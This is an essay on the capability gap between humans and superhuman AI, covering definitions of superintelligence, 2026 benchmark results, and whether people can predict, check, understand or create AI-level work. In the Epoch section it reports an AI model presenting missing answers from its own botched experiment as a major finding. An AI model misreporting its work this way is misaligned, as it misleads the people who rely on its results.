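# The capability gap between humans and superhuman AI: can people still understand, share in and take part in what comes next?

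## What the capability gap is and where it stands

The capability gap is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and what the best people, working with ordinary tools, can do on the same tasks. People are ahead on some tasks, but machines passed them long ago on others, such as arithmetic and chess. The gap has drawn more attention since AI systems began to do work that people had regarded as a mark of high intellect, such as proving new theorems. If these systems surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, it is unclear whether people could still follow what the systems discover, do comparable work themselves, or have much say in what happens next. Writers have discussed that prospect since the 1960s, mostly under the name superintelligence.

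### Superintelligence and its three forms

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superhuman AI in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

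In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as an argument in three steps. He argued that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a war, a disaster or a decision not to build the AI. Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether the machine is conscious. His definition also excludes speed, so a machine that merely thought human thoughts faster would be no more intelligent than a human.

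In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence more broadly, as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and describes three forms it could take.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a copy of a human brain running on a computer at ten thousand times the normal rate, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined output far exceeds that of any existing group. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times the population, where hundreds of thousands of people of Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates this difference by comparing humans with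 other animals. Chimpanzees do not do algebra, and they probably wouldn't even if there were a billion of them or if their brains ran a thousand times faster.

Only quality superintelligence might have thoughts that people could not. A speed superintelligence could write a thesis in an afternoon, but a human examiner could still read it. A planet full of Einsteins would publish more physics than anyone could keep up with, but a reader willing to spend the time could understand any single paper. That would not be true of a quality superintelligence's work if humans stood to it as chimpanzees stand to humans, though whether they would is disputed. The forms are also less separate in practice, since Bostrom expects that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

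### Whether there is one scale to be ahead on

All these definitions depend on the idea that one mind can be more intelligent than another. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects this idea in *The AI Cargo Cult*, arguing that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. Nobody, for example, can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but its other abilities are still those of a squirrel. Kelly expects AI systems to be strange more than superior. He thinks they will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine built since the industrial revolution can beat an average person at every physical task. He expects this to last because, in engineering,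 a design that does everything has to make trade-offs and loses to specialised designs.

Much of this is right, and evidence from 2026 supports some of it, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Even if intelligence is a list of separate abilities with no common unit, one system can score higher than another on every item, which puts it ahead under any reasonable way of combining them. Comparisons fail only when each side leads on something. For practical purposes, the list can also be shorter than Kelly's, since a human lead in an ability like remembering where acorns are buried would reassure few people about their place in science. A system that led on every ability that matters to research, invention and planning would be superintelligent in the sense that concerns people.

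The argument from trade-offs is more serious, because it gives a reason why such a system might never exist. But it shows only that a generalist should lose to specialists built with the same resources, not that it must lose to a human brain, which evolved under tight limits of its own. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us*, written in 2011 and so not a direct answer to Kelly, lists several of these limits. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. The brain is also restricted by the size of the skull and the body's energy supply, while a computer can fill a building. These limits apply even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The essay's prediction that machines would easily inspect and edit their own thinking has aged badly, because the large neural networks that now lead the field are hard for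 anyone to inspect.

Chalmers also anticipated this difficulty, and held that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only an ability that helps in building systems with more of that same ability, and whose growth also increases other abilities people care about. Whether abilities do grow together in this way is an empirical question.

These replies do not rebut Kelly's further point that thinking alone cannot settle how cells age or how to make a fusion reactor work. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living cells have to wait for the cells to change. A very large lead in reasoning might therefore produce results slowly in biology and quickly in mathematics, where there is little to wait for.

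### The uneven gap of late 2026

During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, including results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as teams of professionals. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) concluded that Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, is "almost" artificial general intelligence, by which Mollick means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick still found parts of many tasks where the model did much worse than people, and wrote that these weak spots had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

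The research group Epoch AI has tried to describe them by giving models tasks from its own staff's work and marking the results as it would an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the first large round, in October, used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading that as two-thirds of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it, and because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one example of what went wrong, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to answer in, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented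 the missing answers as a major finding about what those models could do.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out which findings mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 did 17 points better. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index. As Kevin Kelly would expect, two systems with similar scores on a single scale can perform very differently on actual work.

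The Epoch results come from one small organisation with high standards and cover only a handful of tasks. Those tasks lean towards what AI cannot yet do. For example, Epoch dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. A broader measure also shows performance that is low but rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. That share was 2.5% for the best system when the test first appeared, and 15.8% by July 2026 for a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

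Models are also unreliable on simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it tried each variant four times and made no mistakes in the sixteen attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on the stricter measure.

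Some of that drop occurs because small error rates compound over sixteen attempts. The top models got at least some answers right in every family, and when they failed a family, they usually failed just one of its four variants, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time. Visual errors, most often a misjudged position or a miscount, made up 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its sixteen-attempt score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions.

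The comparison shows that people and models struggle with different types of question. The types that people answered more accurately tended to be those that models answered less accurately (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find among the easiest tasks. This doesn't mean that people are better at easy questions overall. The human volunteers, working alone with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, which is below the top models' score on a single try. Each volunteer answered a question only once, so human consistency can't be compared with the models'. The test also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it is useful for finding weak points but a poor guide to how often models err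 in ordinary use.

Other vision tests found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense (2026)* sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual problems and traced 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture doesn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *An Exam for Active Observers (2026)*, whose tasks include counting the separate regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1% and the best model scored 10.6%. Those results date from July, and stronger models have appeared since. No model led on all 21 visual abilities compared in *HumanSightBench (2026)*. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11, and other models led or shared the lead in the rest.

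So no system of late 2026 is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and Kevin Kelly's forecast that no one entity will do everything better than humans still stands. But the gap can open in one field at a time. A mathematician's position depends on how AI does at mathematics, and a model's trouble with coffee mugs does not restore mathematicians' lead in proving theorems.

### What people might lose

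Discussions of the gap often conflate three different losses. People might no longer understand AI's results. They might not share in the benefits or the meaning of those results, where sharing in the meaning is being able to care about a discovery and fit it into one's own picture of the world. Or they might have no part in producing the results and deciding what comes next.

A person can lose any one of these and keep the others. Most patients who take an antibiotic benefit from it without knowing how it works. An amateur may fully understand a proof without having contributed to it. People also commonly direct work they don't fully understand, and the staff of AI companies now do so on a large scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as its employees.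 Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools that show what the agents are doing and monitored the flow of work. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more heavily than most firms, so it does not represent the average workplace. But its experience shows that people's role in the work can change while they remain in charge, because the agents produce too much to read, even if people could understand any single document.

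The more drastic worry behind much of the debate is that people could see and use the results of superhuman minds but never understand or produce work at that level. It can be called the "glass-ceiling worry", after the invisible barrier that keeps employees from senior posts they can see, though this is not an established term. It could come true even if the machines were not hostile and people were healthy, rich and well treated. But the limit would have to be permanent, so if human experts took thirty years to understand a machine's theorem, that would only be a delay. The worry also combines two claims, that people could not understand such work and that they could not produce it. People can sometimes understand what they could not produce, as when listeners follow a fugue that they could not have written. If machines were ahead only in speed and numbers, people could fall far behind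 on the total while each result stayed within their reach. For the full worry to be true, machines would have to be ahead in quality, and no amount of study, explanation or change to human beings could close the gap.

Chalmers sorts the possible futures for humans in a world with superintelligence into extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people have little or no contact with the superintelligent systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world that the other does not enter. People would keep their own science and projects but forgo anything discovered elsewhere, which Chalmers compares to a country shutting out foreign culture and technology. In inferiority, people and the systems share a world and deal with each other, but not as equals. The glass-ceiling worry applies here. Chalmers doubts that this would work well, given how much faster the systems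 would run, and expects that human lives would lose some of their significance even if the systems were kind.

Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers prefers it to the other three options, but accepts that it would be very demanding. Enhanced brains might keep up for a while, but to match the speed of machines in the long run, people would probably have to leave the biological brain behind entirely. Chalmers therefore spends much of the rest of the paper on whether a person who moved onto a computer would still be conscious and still be the same person.

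## Predicting, checking, understanding and creating

People who ask whether anyone could "comprehend" a superhuman AI may mean any of four abilities. Predicting means foreseeing what the AI will do or discover. Checking means establishing that a result is correct. Understanding means grasping why the result holds, well enough to explain it, predict new cases and build on it. Creating means producing a result of that kind oneself. The glass-ceiling worry is about understanding and creating, so showing that people can't predict an AI, or that they can check its work, doesn't settle it.

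### Predicting

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the best-known argument that people could not predict what would happen after superintelligence arrived. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls that arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People forecast by extending what they know about the present world, and Vinge expected this to fail once greater minds were driving events. Science-fiction writers had noticed the problem early because they had to imagine the far future in detail. The article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection of sending the editor John Campbell a story about a human with amplified intelligence, or something similar. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

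Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones, using the example of a speeded-up dog. Bostrom later made the same distinction using chimpanzees. People could imagine the kinds of things a faster human would do, but they might have no idea what to expect from a better kind of mind.

An argument from chess supports part of Vinge's claim. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, though a weaker player may still guess many moves correctly. The chess argument covers only prediction "without machine aid", as Arbital's *Vinge's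 Principle* specifies, because anyone with a second copy of the program can run it and see what it does. The argument also doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which is so simple that people already know the best play.

The programmers could nevertheless predict that Deep Blue would usually win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the driver's turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport. The passenger needs to know only that the driver wants to get there, knows the city and plans well enough to succeed.

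*Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with an imaginary chess player. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. This is because a surprising move is probably a good one that the spectator missed if Deep Blue plays it, but a blunder if RandomBlue does. So knowing that a player is strong helps the spectator predict the result in a way that move-by-move forecasts alone do not.

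One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing remarkable about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The objection is fair, and it also shows that such predictions depend on knowing the goal, in this case the thermostat's setting. The rules of chess define winning, but people may not know what a superintelligence is aiming at. Even if they did, the forecast could be too vague to help much. Someone might confidently predict that an AI will cure a disease without knowing what the cure will be.

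People can make this kind of prediction without being able to check the AI's work. A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can bet on Deep Blue and usually win the bet, but cannot tell whether a particular move was good.

People can also understand things they could never have predicted. An educated person of the sixteenth century knew about guns but could not have foreseen a nuclear bomb. A patient teacher could still have explained how one works. Certain heavy atoms split when a particle called a neutron hits them, and each split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If the number of splits doubles at every step, eighty steps are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium. Repeated doubling would have been familiar, but the physics would have taken much longer to teach, and a pupil who could not read would have needed to learn more basics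 first.

The example shows that a failure to predict is weak evidence of a failure to understand, but it doesn't show that people could learn whatever a superintelligence invents. The bomb was designed by humans whose brains were much like those of people in the sixteenth century, so a sixteenth-century pupil lacked only knowledge. A superintelligence might have abilities that people can't gain through teaching.

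*Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the tenth century who receives an exact blueprint of an air conditioner. This person would not expect the machine to work until somebody explained how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses a similar example but specifies that nobody switches the machine on. If somebody did, the room would get cooler, and the person would know that the design worked but not why.

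### Checking

People can check an air conditioner by trying it out, but trying things out works badly when the effects are slow or dangerous. A treatment for ageing, for example, might take decades to show its side effects. In mathematics and computing there is often a better method, because a correct answer can be easy to recognise even when it is very hard to find.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose somebody at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. With three billion users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a fast way to search them. But to check a proposed group, a computer only has to look up its 44,850 pairs.

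Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP for the class whose answers it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. It applies to mathematics because finding a formal proof of limited length is a problem in NP. As early as 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel observed in a letter to John von Neumann that a machine that could find proofs quickly enough could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

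Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, by people or machines. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96%, down from 97% before AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long the hardest problems in NP must take to solve. A proof that P and NP differ would not prevent AI from finding proofs that people cannot, since it would concern only the worst cases. AI's success at finding proofs also does not show that P equals NP.

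In the Facebook example, the person who found the group can show it. For some claims, it is less obvious what to show. Two networks, each a set of points joined by lines, count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Someone can prove that they are the same by giving the renaming. To prove that they differ, someone has to rule out every possible renaming, and there are more than two quintillion of these for networks of only 20 points.

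In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker asks questions of a much more powerful "prover" whom the checker does not trust. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon found one for this problem:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. The checker shuffles the names of its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
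3. The prover says which network it came from, and the two repeat the process.

If the networks differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover will answer correctly every time. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even an infinitely intelligent prover has to guess and has a one-in-two chance of being right. A bluffer's chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the chance of surviving 40 is about one in a trillion. The coin toss has to stay secret, because a prover who saw it could answer correctly every time even if the networks were the same. Somebody who cannot tell two wines apart can use the same method to find out whether a taster can.

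Interactive proofs can verify much more than this puzzle. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved the theorem IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It means that a checker with little computing time and some random numbers can verify the answers to exactly the questions a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is which player can force a win in a board game on a huge board, if the rules limit the length of the game. Working out the answer could take longer than the age of the universe, but the checker could verify it in a short conversation.

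The earlier work by Lund and colleagues shows how this is possible. Suppose a prover claims to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting 100 switches satisfy a list of conditions. The checker cannot count them, but the conditions can be written as an algebraic formula that equals 1 for settings that satisfy them and 0 for the others. The claimed number is then a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The prover must first supply a short formula for how the sum depends on the first switch. The checker confirms that this short formula's values for "off" and "on" add up to the claimed total. The checker then puts a random number into it in place of the first switch and asks the prover to justify the result.

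If the original total was false, the short formula must be false too. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at only a few points, so when the checker picks a random number, the prover almost always has another false claim to defend. After 100 rounds, the checker has replaced every switch with a number and can calculate the final value without help, so it will almost certainly catch a prover who lied.

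This argument sets no limit on how far ahead the prover may be, so a wide capability gap does not by itself stop people from checking an AI's answers. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited power, and a real AI that reaches a correct answer but cannot answer the checker's questions would fail the test. The question must also be mathematically precise, which rules out asking whether a treaty is fair or whether a drug will be safe in thirty years. Some precise questions are out of reach too. For example, no such conversation can settle, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

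People also need to make sure that the checked statement is the one they care about. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but if somebody translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, it will confirm a proof of a different theorem (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*).

Zero-knowledge proofs, also invented by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, are the most extreme separation of checking from understanding. They convince the checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The game with the two networks is almost an example. A checker who follows the rules knows the right answer in every round before the prover gives it and could have written out the whole conversation alone, so the prover's answers reveal only that the networks differ. But a dishonest checker could submit a third network and learn which of the two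 it matches, and a full zero-knowledge version needs an extra step to prevent this.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson later showed that every statement with a short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, if secure encryption exists. Their method can use a map coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, the prover swaps the three colours at random and seals each country's colour in an envelope. The checker picks one border and opens the envelopes for the countries on either side. An honest prover always passes, and the checker sees only two different colours, which reveal nothing about the rest of the map because the colours are swapped again each round. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must be wrong. On a map with 100 borders, a cheat therefore has at least a 1% chance of being caught in each round, and at most about two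 chances in a billion of surviving 2,000 rounds.

For any theorem, a computer can turn the search for a proof up to a given length into a map-colouring problem of this type. Someone who has a proof could therefore convince every mathematician that the theorem is true while keeping the entire argument secret. The mathematicians could then safely use the theorem without having learned any ideas from its proof.

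### Understanding

Mathematicians normally want to understand a proof as well as check it. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The companion paper was useful because checking a proof is different from understanding it.

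Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds. On one traditional view, to understand a fact is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) describes this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is true can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. James Woodward similarly connects explanation with being able to say what would have happened if conditions had been different. Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation.

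These accounts partly overlap. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a less demanding one, which does not require anyone to put an explanation into words. A child who can tell unfamiliar cats from dogs understands something about cats and dogs, and an athlete who catches a ball understands something about how balls move. For Freeborn, understanding requires an internal model that follows real regularities, is properly connected to what it models, and yields predictions that do not come from luck or memory. On this account, both people and machines can understand.

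Freeborn separates understanding from memorising by asking how much a theory shortens the description of the data:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) is the length of the theory, and L(D | H) is the length of what must be added to the theory to recover the data. Someone who memorises a table of Mars's past positions has shortened nothing, because every new observation makes the table longer. An ellipse and a few corrections take less space than the table and also let us predict where Mars will be next year. But a shorter description is not always a good theory. A program that recognises an animal by the background of the photograph has compressed its examples, but it will fail as soon as the background changes.

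Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had accurate positions for the planets and could predict their movements in the short term. Johannes Kepler derived such positions from elliptical orbits, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss gave a reason for the square, which is that an influence spreading evenly from a point in three-dimensional space weakens at that rate. Each understood more than the one before, but none understood everything. People could likewise understand part of what an AI discovers, so whether they understand it may not have a yes-or-no answer.

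The accounts suggest practical tests for someone who has studied an AI's proof:

- Can they explain the main idea to a newcomer, and answer questions that the written proof does not cover?
- If somebody weakens one of the theorem's assumptions, can they say whether the result still holds and which step would fail?
- Can they use the method on a neighbouring problem?
- Can they shorten the proof, or say which parts are routine?

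The cases have to be new, because people can pass a test on familiar ones from memory. For this reason, experiments that teach chess grandmasters ideas from a stronger program test them on new positions. A fluent explanation alone is weak evidence of understanding, because people can repeat an explanation they haven't grasped. The second and third tests are harder to pass by repetition.

Compression also suggests that some truths may offer little to understand. Chess databases that list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left contain forced wins lasting hundreds of moves, often with no visible plan. These wins may have a good explanation that nobody has found. But if they are just the outcome of an enormous number of separate cases, a superintelligence would have no shorter explanation to grasp either, and people who don't understand them would be missing nothing.

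### Creating

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard carried the words "What I cannot create, I do not understand." A plausible reading is that someone who understands a result can rebuild it without looking it up. The literal reading, that they could have discovered it themselves, is less plausible because it would mean that almost nobody understands relativity. Rebuilding a result is demanding but much easier than discovering it, because the student already knows that the result is true, that a proof exists, roughly how long it is and which tools it needs. The discoverer knew none of this and might have spent years trying to prove something false.

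A proof can be much harder to find than to understand, even when it is short. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an eight-page AI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which are troublesome objects in number theory, do not exist. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for decades. After the AI produced one, Bill Banks wrote a longer explanation, Bryce Kerr found a six-page version and Ben Green found a five-page one. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, asked why everyone had missed an argument that fits on five pages.

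Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, told Scientific American for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that believing Erdős's conjecture had probably kept people from disproving it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the magazine that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from spending time on it. If these explanations are right, people could have created such results with more luck, more persistence or a different guess about the answer.

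That conclusion needs some caution, because a path looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out, and nobody can test whether the same experts would have found it themselves. Mathematicians also understood these results quickly, so the results are weak evidence of what people could have done with harder ones.

For many purposes it doesn't matter who created a result. An engineer can use, adapt and teach a theorem without being able to discover it, and most people couldn't have discovered most of what they know. It matters more if the AI becomes unavailable or its owners stop sharing what it finds, because people who can only learn such results would then have no source of comparable ones. It also matters to people who work in order to discover things. Someone who understood everything an AI discovered but could never make a discovery at that level would have escaped half of the glass-ceiling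 worry.

Understanding and creating overlap, however, because building on a result is part of understanding it and requires some originality. Aaronson reports on a new algorithm for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Its three human authors wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had verified the work and then simplified it. Finding a simpler argument is also creative, as it was for Kerr and Green. People who understand superhuman work might therefore be able to extend it a little, even if they could not have produced it themselves.

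| Ability | What it lets a person do | Example of having it without the next ability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Prepare for what an AI will do or bring about | A novice expects Deep Blue to win but cannot tell whether a move is good |
| Checking | Rely on a result without trusting whoever produced it | A checker knows that a map has a valid colouring but has learned nothing about the colouring |
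| Understanding | Explain a result, adapt it to new cases and see where it stops applying | A reader follows a five-page proof that experts failed to find for decades |
| Creating | Make discoveries at the same level without depending on an AI to supply them | None, as this is the last of the four |

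## The argument that some truths are closed to human minds

People often fail to understand something at first and manage it later, so the glass-ceiling worry needs a reason to expect that some failures would be permanent. Philosophers and cognitive scientists worked out such a reason in the late twentieth century, though most of them were thinking about consciousness, not AI. A kind of mind is "cognitively closed" to an idea if it cannot form or grasp that idea, however long it tries. Applied to superhuman AI, the argument from cognitive closure has four premises:

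1. The human mind is a finite organ that evolution shaped.
2. Any such mind has thoughts it cannot think, as a dog cannot grasp prime numbers.
3. A different or greater mind could think some of those thoughts.
4. Later science and technology will depend on them.

If all four premises are true, people will end up living with science and technology that no human can understand or add to. The philosopher Owen Flanagan called supporters of cognitive closure the "new mysterians". They have mostly defended the first three premises, for different reasons.

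### Why a mind might have closed areas

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most general reason. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he argued that every finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This would apply to an AI as much as to a brain. But having a structure does not by itself make a mind narrow. Fodor's *Modularity of Mind* (1983) mentions that even a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, needs a tape, a reader and a controller. With only those parts, it can run any program that an ordinary computer can, given enough tape and time.

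In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) points out that the genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. He expects that whatever enables people to form scientific theories likewise puts some theories out of reach. Chomsky calls questions that people can answer in principle "problems" and the rest "mysteries", and a mystery for one species may be easy for another. For example, rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much training they get. The view that human understanding has such limits is called "mysterianism", but Chomsky considers it a truism.

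The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes this limit to natural selection, which did not shape the human mind to answer every question. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) notes that people cannot hold ten thousand words in short-term memory, see ultraviolet light or mentally rotate an object in four dimensions. Perhaps they are similarly unable to explain free will or sentience, and creatures with other faculties might easily understand explanations that people could not follow. As indirect evidence, Pinker argues that the best thinkers have made no progress on these puzzles in millennia, and that the puzzles seem different in kind from hard scientific problems. Scientists may never fully explain how an egg becomes an animal, but they know what sort of theory would do it, whereas nobody can imagine what sort of theory would explain sentience. Pinker (2000) was more cautious in *Will the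 Mind Figure Out How the Brain Works?*, written for *Time*, and thought it equally foolish to predict that people will explain how the brain gives rise to the mind and to predict that they won't.

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary "Humean mind", named after David Hume, who held that all ideas are copies of sense impressions. A mind that worked like that could never form the idea of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It could watch iron rust and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation, so an ordinary chemical process would seem miraculous to it.

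McGinn thinks that people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains it, but people cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and studying the brain from outside does not reveal this either. McGinn later added a conjecture about why, called CALM ("Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings"). According to CALM, people understand a thing by breaking it into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine. That works for a molecule or a sentence, but McGinn holds that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this way. The conjecture is useful because it specifies that a closed truth would be one that cannot be broken down into elements and laws. Boudry and colleagues object that it is speculative and has little connection with current cognitive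 science.

### Yampolskiy's application to AI

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from philosophical puzzles to the decisions of advanced AI systems. Unexplainability is the claim that an AI could not explain some of its decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

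Suppose a neural network approves or rejects loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every number in the network would be accurate but useless. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that also affected the decision. Yampolskiy compares a perfect explanation to compressing a file without losing anything, which is not always possible. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N ones and zeros, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string a shorter version of its own. An AI could limit itself to decisions with short explanations, but then it would sometimes have to reject the best decision.

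The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and nearly all of those are patternless. A decision usually works because it exploits some regularity in the world, and regularities make compression possible. Ordinary explanations also never meet the standard of complete accuracy. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without describing every part of the engine. By that standard, people are already incomprehensible to themselves, since, as Yampolskiy mentions, they cannot say how they recognise faces.

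The loan example also concerns how the AI reached its decision, not why the decision is right. In another of Yampolskiy's examples, a chess program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is complete even though it leaves out everything that happened inside the program. Similarly, a mathematician can read an AI's proof without knowing anything about the network that found it. People often do not need to understand an AI's workings to understand its discoveries, though they may need to in order to judge whether it is safe.

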